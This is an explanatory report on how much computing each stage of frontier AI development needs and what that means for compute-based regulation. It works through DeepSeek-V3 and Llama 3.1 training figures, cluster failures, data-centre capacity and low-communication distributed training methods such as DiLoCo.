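# Which stages of frontier AI development need continuous access to large computing clusters

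## The stages of development and the questions to ask of each

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set by training rather than by hand. Developers first pretrain the model to predict very large amounts of text and other data. They then fine-tune it, often add distillation from another model, and finally give the finished model tools and extra running time. These stages differ widely in the computing hardware they need.

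The differences between stages matter because governments have begun to regulate AI partly through hardware. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Such rules affect a stage of development only to the extent that it needs the chips or computing they cover. A rule about large clusters (sets of AI chips joined by fast links so they can work on one job) will probably not affect a stage that a developer can complete on a few dozen chips.

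### Why governments look to computing

The argument in its present form goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which credits Tim Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. The paper starts from the technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing. Anyone who holds a dataset or an algorithm can copy it and pass it on, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to supply. Officials can count chips and add up their rated speeds. A large training run is detectable because it occupies thousands of specialised chips in a data centre with a heavy power supply. A small number of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that, early in a model's life, developers can measure the computing used to train it and outsiders can verify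 the figure.

This reasoning is most persuasive for a developer who starts from nothing. Pretraining produces a file of weights, which is as easy to copy as data. Anyone who obtains the file can begin the later stages without the chips that produced it. Sastry and colleagues list among their concerns that an enhancement that takes little computing might drastically change what a model can do, but they still recommend excluding small-scale computing from regulation to protect privacy and ordinary users. How much later-stage development this would leave unregulated depends on how much computing those stages take.

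### From raw data to a working system

Pretraining starts with a network design, weights that carry no knowledge yet, and a huge collection of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the model has become a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Some developers then lengthen the passages that the model can handle at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-V3, the worked example below, in two steps, to about 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens (DeepSeek, 2024). This report treats context extension as the last part of pretraining, though DeepSeek lists it separately.

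Post-training covers every later step that changes the weights. Fine-tuning trains the base model's weights further on much less material. In supervised fine-tuning, the material is a set of prepared examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scorer rates each attempt (called a rollout), and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a simple program, such as one that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs code against test cases, or a second model trained to judge answers. RL therefore alternates between training and inference (running a trained model to produce outputs). Both kinds of fine-tuning change the model's weights but not its size.

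In distillation, a student model acquires some of a teacher model's abilities by learning from the teacher's outputs or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible outputs. Developers often use distillation to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but the student can also be large, and distillation can be part of fine-tuning. For example, DeepSeek used R1, its model for long step-by-step reasoning, to generate many of the examples for the supervised fine-tuning of V3, a very large model.

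Augmentation makes a finished model more useful without changing its weights. The developer or a customer connects the model to a search engine or a code interpreter, wraps it in agent software that lets it work through a task in many steps, or lets it use more computing on each answer. All the computing in this stage is inference.

Inference also uses most AI computing, and already did in early 2024 according to Sastry and colleagues, although one training run takes vastly more computing than one answer. Inference computing is spread over a great many separate jobs, so a very large total does not by itself imply a large cluster. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that training uses a large amount of computing in a fairly short time inside one closed system, usually a supercomputer, whereas each generated text can come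 from its own copy of the model on separate machines.

### Four questions behind "needs a large cluster"

Someone who says that a stage needs a large cluster may mean any of four things, and one can be true of a stage even if the other three are not.

How much computing does the stage take in total? The total is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. A developer with fewer chips can reach the same total by running them for longer, unless the wait would make the model obsolete.

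How tightly must the chips be linked? A frontier model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so developers split it across many, and the chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout every training step. DeepSeek trained V3 on servers of eight chips each, with links of about 160 gigabytes per second inside a server and 50 between servers. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks, which DeepSeek spread across groups of eight servers. This required so much traffic between servers that communication took about as long as computation, so DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the two to run at the same time. Servers that answer unrelated questions with their own copies of a model do not need to exchange this traffic.

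How long must the work run, and what does the developer lose if access stops? Developers save checkpoints, copies of a run from which they can resume, so an interruption normally loses them only the work done since the last checkpoint and the time until an adequate cluster is available again. Interruptions are routine at this scale. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the hardware behind the model, notes that the failure of a single server or chip can force a costly restart, and that the chance of such a failure rises in proportion to the size of the system. A regulator who cuts off access halfway through a run therefore delays it. Whether the delay becomes permanent depends on whether the developer can take the checkpoint to another cluster.

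Another question to ask of each stage is what it needs besides computing. Pretraining needs trillions of tokens of data. Post-training needs far less data but a more varied set of inputs. Post-training DeepSeek-V3 required the base model's weights, 1.5 million examples, R1 to generate the reasoning examples, an older DeepSeek model to generate the non-reasoning examples, human annotators to check the non-reasoning examples, a compiler to test code, and a reward model to judge open-ended answers. A rule on chips doesn't directly restrict any of these inputs, and a shortage of one may constrain a developer more than computing does.

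### Two formulas

Two short formulas turn the questions about total computing and running time into numbers. The first estimates the total:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Parameters here are the same thing as weights. Active parameters are those used to process a given token. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction. The factor of 6 arises because training takes three rounds of matrix multiplication per token, one to make the prediction and two to work out how to correct it, and each round takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Inference involves only the prediction, so its factor is about 2.

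The second formula converts the total into time:

**time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. It is never close to 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At the same utilisation, a job takes twice as long on half as many chips.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with an unusually complete account of its computing. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

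The cluster consisted of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips to satisfy export rules. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion FLOP per second on each chip during training and a utilisation of 38.9%, which implies a peak of about 989 trillion. The second formula gives 48 days with these figures. DeepSeek reported 3.7 days per trillion tokens, which comes to about 54 days.

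Most of the gap arises because the first formula ignores attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The computation attention requires depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. Zhao and colleagues include it and count 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with the formula's 222 billion. Their figure brings the total to 3.7×10^24 FLOP and the time to 54 days, in line with what DeepSeek reported. For Meta's dense model with 405 billion parameters, they count 2,448 billion FLOP per token, very close to the formula's 2,430 billion. Across the four models they compare, the true factor ranges from about 5.5 to 7.4. The formula is therefore accurate enough to estimate a model's compute to the nearest factor of ten, but not to settle whether a model close to a legal threshold exceeds it.

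Utilisation depends on which number format's peak speed it is measured against. DeepSeek ran most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which in theory doubles a chip's speed, but Zhao and colleagues measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak. Against the 8-bit peak, utilisation for the same run would be about 19%. Either figure gives the same training time, provided it is used with the peak for the same format.

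DeepSeek also broke down its chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) by stage. The last column below shows how long each stage would occupy the whole cluster, calculated by dividing its chip-hours by 2,048.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Share of total | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 95.6% | 54 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | 4.3% | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% | 2.4 hours |
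| Total | 2,788,000 | 100% | 57 days |

At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the whole training run cost $5.576 million, including about $10,000 for post-training. On 256 chips, an eighth of the cluster, with the same utilisation, pretraining would have taken more than fourteen months and post-training about 20 hours.

The cluster's size was partly a result of regulation. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that they installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This is some support for the claim that authorities can keep chips from a developer. It is weaker support for the claim that doing so keeps the developer from the frontier, since in DeepSeek's own evaluations V3's results were comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed models of the day.

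### What the shares leave out

The figure of 5,000 chip-hours deserves some suspicion because it covers only the last step, and everything that step depended on already existed. DeepSeek's table has no line for building R1 or for running it to write the examples, and the company states that its total excludes earlier research and trial runs. In one trial, DeepSeek trained a model with 20.9 billion active parameters on 540 billion tokens, which by the first formula took about 7×10^22 FLOP, or 2% of the final pretraining run. DeepSeek reports four runs of roughly that size. If the chips worked at the same speed throughout, each took around ten times as much computing as all the post-training listed in the table.

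Even so, the common view at the time was that one stage dominated. A diagram from early 2025 by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, attributes about 99% of the computing used in development to pretraining and about 1% to enhancements such as fine-tuning. DeepSeek's figures fit that split if context extension counts as pretraining, which brings pretraining's share to 99.8%, but that share falls below 96% if context extension counts as an enhancement.

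The word "training" is uncertain in the same way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, there was no agreed standard for measuring the computing used in training, and published estimates usually covered only the final pretraining run, leaving out test runs and anything done afterwards. Leaving out post-training hardly mattered when it used less than one per cent of the computing. Developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, so an estimate that stops at the end of pretraining can now miss a substantial part of the total.

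## Pretraining on a single large cluster

Of all the stages, pretraining most clearly needs a large cluster, and the best public account of how it uses one is still Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The paper describes the pretraining of the largest Llama 3.1 model, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The run took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Developers have since done larger runs but have published far less about them.

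### How thousands of chips share one step

Pretraining proceeds in steps, each using one batch of text. For most of Meta's run, a batch held about 16 million tokens. The training software uses the model's errors on the batch to calculate a gradient for every weight, a number that indicates in which direction and how strongly to change that weight. It then updates the weights. Meta scheduled 1.2 million steps. At the speed Meta measured, 400 trillion FLOP per second on each chip, a step with 16 million tokens took about six seconds.

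The 405 billion weights of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model take up 810 GB in a 16-bit format, about ten times the 80 GB of memory on an H100 GPU. Training also has to store gradients, intermediate results and the running averages that the optimizer keeps for each weight. Meta therefore used three methods at once to split the work across GPUs.

Most of the arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Meta cut each matrix into eight slices, one for each chip in a server. Each chip computed only part of a result, and the eight had to combine their parts before any could continue. This happened in each of the model's 126 layers, in both the forward and backward passes through the model, so the chips in a server exchanged data almost constantly.

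Meta also divided the layers among a chain of 16 servers. Each server held about eight layers and passed its results to the next. Once the last server had measured the error, the corrections traveled back along the chain. The software fed the batch through in small pieces so that later servers could start before the first had finished the whole batch. This kept most servers busy most of the time.

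Such a chain of 128 chips holds one complete copy of the model. Meta ran 128 copies in parallel and gave each its own 16 passages of 8,192 tokens per step. The copies compute different gradients from their different text, so they have to combine these gradients before updating any weights. Otherwise they would become 128 different models. In the last phase of pretraining, when the passages grew to 131,072 tokens, Meta also divided each passage among 16 groups of chips, which left enough chips for only eight copies.

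Meta arranged the job so that the heaviest traffic traveled the shortest distance. It kept the slices of a matrix inside one server, where the links are fastest. The gradients could cross the whole building, because the software can send them while the chips are still computing. Even so, every chip had a 400-gigabit-per-second connection to the network outside its server. The network connected chips at full speed in groups of 3,072. It joined eight of these groups in one building, but the links between groups could carry only a seventh of the traffic that the chips could produce.

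The chips in the cluster work in sync. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a single slow chip can delay thousands of others, and that when the chips pause or resume together, a data centre's power draw can change abruptly by tens of megawatts.

### The gradients on an ordinary line

Developers don't pretrain models this large over the internet because sending the gradients would take too long. In a 16-bit format, the gradients of the 405-billion-parameter model come to about 810 GB. A line of 100 megabits per second, typical of a good home connection, would need 18 hours to send them once, while Meta's cluster finished a whole training step in six seconds. With one such transfer per step, 1.2 million steps would take about 2,500 years.

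Inside the cluster, each chip handles only its share of the gradients, a 128th of the total or about 6.3 GB. A 400-gigabit-per-second link carries that in about an eighth of a second. Meta actually summed the gradients in a 32-bit format, which doubles both the 18 hours and the eighth of a second, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the computing behind AI models, did a similar calculation in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). It assumed a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, 32-bit gradients and a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each update would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Both results assume that the chips exchange full gradients at every step, which low-communication training avoids.

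A single cluster can now span several nearby buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta network for more than 100,000 chips, which is too large for one building. The delay before a message arrives is 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building as between chips in the same rack, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building, so that only the gradients exchanged between copies have to travel between buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), which covers the same network, adds that the software has to send messages large enough to keep the long links full but not so large that they cause congestion.

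A developer can't add chips indefinitely, either. If the batch stays the same size, adding copies of the model leaves less text for each copy and increases the time spent on communication. When Meta doubled its chips from 8,192 to 16,384, utilisation fell only slightly, from 43% to 41%. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, moving data between and within chips becomes a serious obstacle to single runs above roughly 2×10^28 FLOP, unless developers can make batches much larger. That is about forty times the largest run for which Epoch has published an estimate.

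### What "continuous" means in practice

Pretraining stops and restarts even when nobody interferes with it. During 54 days of the Llama 3.1 run, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults and the rest to software bugs, network problems and other causes, though accounts of the run often call all 419 hardware failures.

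Despite the failures, Meta's chips spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Otherwise, software found the fault and restarted the job from the last checkpoint. A checkpoint has to contain the running averages as well as the weights, so it is several times larger than the finished model. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that saving one takes about 2.5 seconds with storage that accepts 2 terabytes per second. These figures imply a checkpoint of about 5 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

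Failures matter more as clusters grow. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on making training resilient to interruptions, cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 chips.

For the Llama 3.1 run, *TrainMover* reports an interval of 2.7 hours between interruptions. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes. A restart took up to 10 minutes, including more than three for the chips to connect to one another. A 10-minute restart left 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%.

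Meta limited the disruption from chip failures by letting each copy of the model fail separately. If a chip breaks, only the copy running on it goes offline, and the others keep training on their own text. The repaired copy fetches the current weights from other copies and contributes a gradient of zero to the step in which it rejoins. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80%. The evidence that the method does not harm the model comes from much smaller experiments, on 256 chips.

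The 18-minute figure may be pessimistic. On a job with about 32,000 chips, Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers and kept useful training time at 95–97%. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Epoch is far more optimistic, calculating that failures would take up most of the time only at around 70 million chips. However, its calculation is based on the few seconds needed to save a checkpoint, and Meta found that restarting a very large job takes minutes.

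A run can also be completed with much less regular access than Meta had. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of language models trained on a new supercomputer with a job queue. Whenever a fault stopped the run, staff had to submit a new job to the queue by hand. The model with 7 billion parameters took 49 days of effective training time, and the developers expected the one with 40 billion to take about 215. These models are far from the frontier, but resuming from a checkpoint works the same way for a large model. The number of chips can also change. Meta's run used 8,192 chips in one configuration and 16,384 in another.

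Pretraining therefore needs a large cluster for a long total time, but it can tolerate gaps.

### Why delay is still costly

If runs can stop and resume, a developer with few chips might train for several years. The main argument against this is that the resulting model would be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about 8.6 months (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2) are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them.

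A short derivation gives the same number. Epoch assumes that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance each year. Together these make a fixed budget 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as productive with every year that the developer waits, which is a continuous growth rate *g* of ln 4.05, or 1.40 per year. Suppose the model has to be ready by a fixed date, and the developer commits to its chips and methods on the first day of a run of length *T*. A longer run has more time to compute but has to start earlier, with worse technology:

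**useful computing ∝ T × e^(−gT)**

This is largest when *T* = 1/*g*, which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months.

A run somewhat longer than nine months is still close to optimal, however. By the same formula, a twelve-month run achieves 94% of the maximum and a two-year run 46%. The formula's assumptions are also open to question. Epoch itself points out that developers can add new chips during a run, although money spent on chips early can't be spent on better ones later. A developer cut off from better chips by export controls has less reason to wait for them. If the formula includes only improvements in algorithms, the best length rises to about eleven months, so even this developer gains little from very long runs.

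If a training run must finish within a set time, it needs a minimum number of chips. At 40% utilisation, finishing within 8.6 months takes about 400 H100s for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, 4,200 for one the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, and 56,000 for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP. A developer who loses access for one month in nine needs about an eighth more chips to finish on the same date.

Epoch finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, further growth in training compute would have to come from more or better chips.

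### The size of recent runs and sites

Epoch AI lists the largest known training run as that of Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released the model in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for 102 days, and cost about $490 million. These are rough figures for the model's training as a whole, derived largely from vague public statements by xAI. Together, the FLOP and H100-hour estimates imply a utilisation of 57% at the H100's 16-bit peak speed, far above the 38–43% that Meta achieved. Some use of 8-bit arithmetic or an error in either estimate could explain the gap.

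The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are even less certain. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low end of both ranges gives 1.2×10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but Epoch AI's table of models above 10^25 FLOP lists 6.4×10^25, labelled low-precision. For many closed models, Epoch AI has to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

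Epoch AI's table includes no closed models from 2026, and it gives no training compute figure for several from 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate had continued after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be near 5×10^27 FLOP. But growth has not been smooth, and Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

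Data centres are easier to measure than training runs because satellites can photograph them. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the largest sites in late 2026. IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware, and an H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
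| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The ranking of the largest data centers is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, puts New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, a margin wider than the gap between the two sites. The growth in capacity is much clearer. According to Epoch, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was below 100,000 H100-equivalents.

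If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for one training run at 40% utilisation, it could repeat a run of Grok 4's size in about 10 days and complete a run of 5×10^27 FLOP in about 100. The real times would be longer, because a site's capacity is an upper bound on the cluster available for a single run. Epoch counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them, and it lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI.

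China's sites are smaller but large enough for runs of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is about 75,000 to 105,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the estimate used for Colossus 2. A run of Grok 4's size would take five to six months there at the same utilisation, which Huawei's chips may not reach.

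### The computing around the final run

The discussion so far has covered only the cluster needed for a single final training run. Laboratories use most of their development computing for other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models.

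| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their stock market listing documents. OpenAI's total is less certain because it comes from press reports of what the company told investors in September 2024, before the year was over. It also includes $1 billion of research costs that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for 2024. With $1 billion instead, the final runs would have made up about 12% of the total. The costs of the final runs are also estimates,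 and a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's.

These are also shares of spending, which overstate how much computation the experiments involve. Chips sit idle more often during research, while staff fix failed jobs or prepare the next test. But spending is probably the better measure for a rule on access to chips, since the developer still has to rent idle chips.

To decide how large its flagship model should be, Meta trained a series of small models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP each. It fitted a curve to the results and extended it to the planned compute budget, which suggested training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. It used similar series to choose the mix of training data. To test a new dataset, it continued training a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters on another 40 billion tokens, 30% of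 them from the new dataset.

None of these experiments needs a frontier cluster by itself. The largest of the small models used about 1/3,800 of the final run's compute, and 1,024 H100s could train it in under seven hours. Many such jobs can run at once on separate groups of chips, even in separate buildings. Trial runs close to full size and training runs for large models that the developer decides not to release are harder to split up.

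Experiments keep a laboratory's demand for computing steady. A final training run occupies its chips for a few months, and before and after it the same chips can be used to develop the training recipe for the next model. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used computing equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and development and serving its users. Half of 1.7 million H100s is many times what one run of GPT-4.5's size would occupy. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that Fairwater Atlanta could already complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. Such capacity is as useful for large experiments as for final runs.

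Losing access between final runs would therefore also hurt a developer at the frontier, though less if it could copy a recipe that others had already found. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip many experiments by learning from the leaders, and should therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this idea but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. If it is right, a follower with a few months on a borrowed cluster could get much further than the leaders' total spending suggests.

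### The training data

Pretraining text takes up little storage. Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens average about 3.9 characters each, which comes to some 61 terabytes, or a handful of large hard drives. Other recent models train on similar amounts of text. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pretraining on 504 chips, cites Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage that was trained on 20 trillion tokens.

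Collecting and cleaning this text is itself a large job. Meta took much of its data from the web, extracted the text from the pages, removed duplicates and personal information, and used small models to pick out the better documents. About half of the final mix was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Each machine can filter its own documents, so this work does not need tightly linked chips. A developer can also finish most of it before the training run begins.

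In practice the training data are stored next to the chips. Meta's cluster had 240 petabytes of fast storage, about 4,000 times the size of the text. The engineers' main difficulty with this storage was the burst of traffic whenever thousands of chips saved a checkpoint. Reading the text requires much less bandwidth. One batch of 16 million tokens is about 66 MB, and the cluster processed one every six seconds, or about 85 megabits per second. The line that would take 18 hours to send the gradients once could deliver the training text at that rate.

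A developer could therefore keep the text in another city, or carry all of it to the cluster on a few drives before training starts. Meta changed the data mix during the run, adding recent web pages and more mathematics and cutting back sources that had turned out to be poor. The data needed for those changes is also small enough to send over an ordinary connection or carry on a drive.

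## Pretraining spread over several sites

An ordinary connection can carry the text for a pretraining run but is too slow for the gradients that copies of the model exchange. To spread a run over several sites, developers can either build faster connections or change the training method so that the copies exchange much less data.

A large company with several data centres can do both, but small contributors who pool their chips over the internet have to change the method. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training distributed when one organisation coordinates the sites, and decentralised when a community contributes the chips without a central coordinator. Epoch AI and many others call both kinds "decentralized", so readers can easily mistake evidence about Google's data centres for evidence about volunteers.

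### One company, several data centres

Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. OpenAI also used several data centres for GPT-4.5, although Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between them are not public.

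Developers usually spread a pretraining run over several sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical run drawing 10 gigawatts, more than any American utility could easily supply at one site. The design places data centres near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them with 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Together the data centres would hold about 3.7 million chips and complete a run of 5×10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days.

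The sites in this design exchange full gradients at every step, as the copies in a single cluster do, so the design works only if the exchange is short compared with the step. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, 2,000 trillion tokens of training data and batches of 1.1 billion tokens. Training then takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each, and Epoch allows a quarter of a second, about 5% of a step, for the exchange. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km of fibre, and sending 72 trillion gradients of 16 bits each over a link of 6 petabits per second takes about another 190 milliseconds. The total is just under the limit, so the run would take at most five days longer than in a single cluster.

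Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch still estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, with $290 million going to fibre and its installation and the rest to switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion, and the chips and servers another $150 billion.

The batch size is less certain than the cost. The largest batch in DeepSeek-V3's training was 63 million tokens, and Epoch extrapolates to 1.1 billion from research in which the largest useful batch grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. If useful batches are only a quarter as large, each step lasts 1.2 seconds and the same exchange adds 18%. The company could buy more bandwidth, but it could not get below the 24 milliseconds.

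Epoch expects companies to prefer a single campus for as long as they can get enough power for one. Long links add points of failure, each state has its own permits, and some future training method may need closer connections. But utilities hesitate to commit several gigawatts to one customer, and in the United States a request to connect more than 200 megawatts takes over 55 months. Epoch thinks companies will spread their runs over several sites once they need more than about 10 gigawatts. This would change where frontier pretraining happens but have little effect on who can do it, since a distributed run would still need millions of chips under one owner.

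### Exchanging updates less often

Developers without dedicated fibre need low-communication training. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers published in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every group of chips receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each group trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, *H*, and sends nothing to the others.
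3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference records how far, and in which direction, its training has moved the model.
4. The groups average these differences.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the starting weights, and all groups continue from the result.

In symbols, with *θ* for the weights and *M* for the number of groups:

**Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_group)**

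**θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ)**

In the last step, DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates forward. This gives a much better model than subtracting Δ alone, which would make the new weights the average of the groups' weights.

The groups now communicate once every *H* steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would cut the time spent sending gradients over a 100-megabit-per-second line from 2,500 years to five. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 would cut it further, to about 15 months.

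In the original method, the groups exchange all their data at once and sit idle until they finish. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time. Training continues during each exchange, and each group applies the combined fragment a few steps later.

The groups still had to keep pace with one another, so a single broken or slow one could hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Google that removes this constraint. A central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared weights. Each group trains at its own speed and reports how many steps and tokens it has processed. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it from the groups that are ready. It needs only a minimum number of groups, usually one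 in the experiments, but waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It then merges the fragments, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends the result back. A group that has broken down fetches the current weights when it returns.

The evidence for this system is partly simulated. The Google team modelled 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 58% in an ordinary run that can drop broken chips and continue. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, gives 27% for ordinary training, but that figure matches a version that can't drop broken chips, so 58% is the fairer comparison. It also gives a simulated bandwidth requirement for eight data centres of 0.84 gigabits per second,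 compared with 198 for ordinary training.

The models were real but small. Without simulated failures, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for ordinary training. Douillard also reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centres can largely provide those speeds. This shows that the method works over long distances, but its performance at frontier size remains an open question because the model has only about a thirtieth as many parameters as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

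### Why more groups mean more waste

While a group trains alone, its copy of the model adapts to its own share of the text. When the groups average their changes, the parts the changes have in common remain and much of the rest cancels out. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the changes were almost at right angles to one another, except in the part of the model that represents individual tokens. The average of *M* such changes, each of length *R*, has a length of about *R*/√*M*. With 16 groups, the shared model therefore moves about a quarter as far as each group did.

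The Google team compensates by averaging the length and the direction separately, so that the combined change is as long as the individual ones. This helped a lot with 16 groups but did not remove the loss. In tests on models with 2 billion parameters, the average score on vision tasks was 36.8 with 2 groups and 33.6 with 16. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce the gap.

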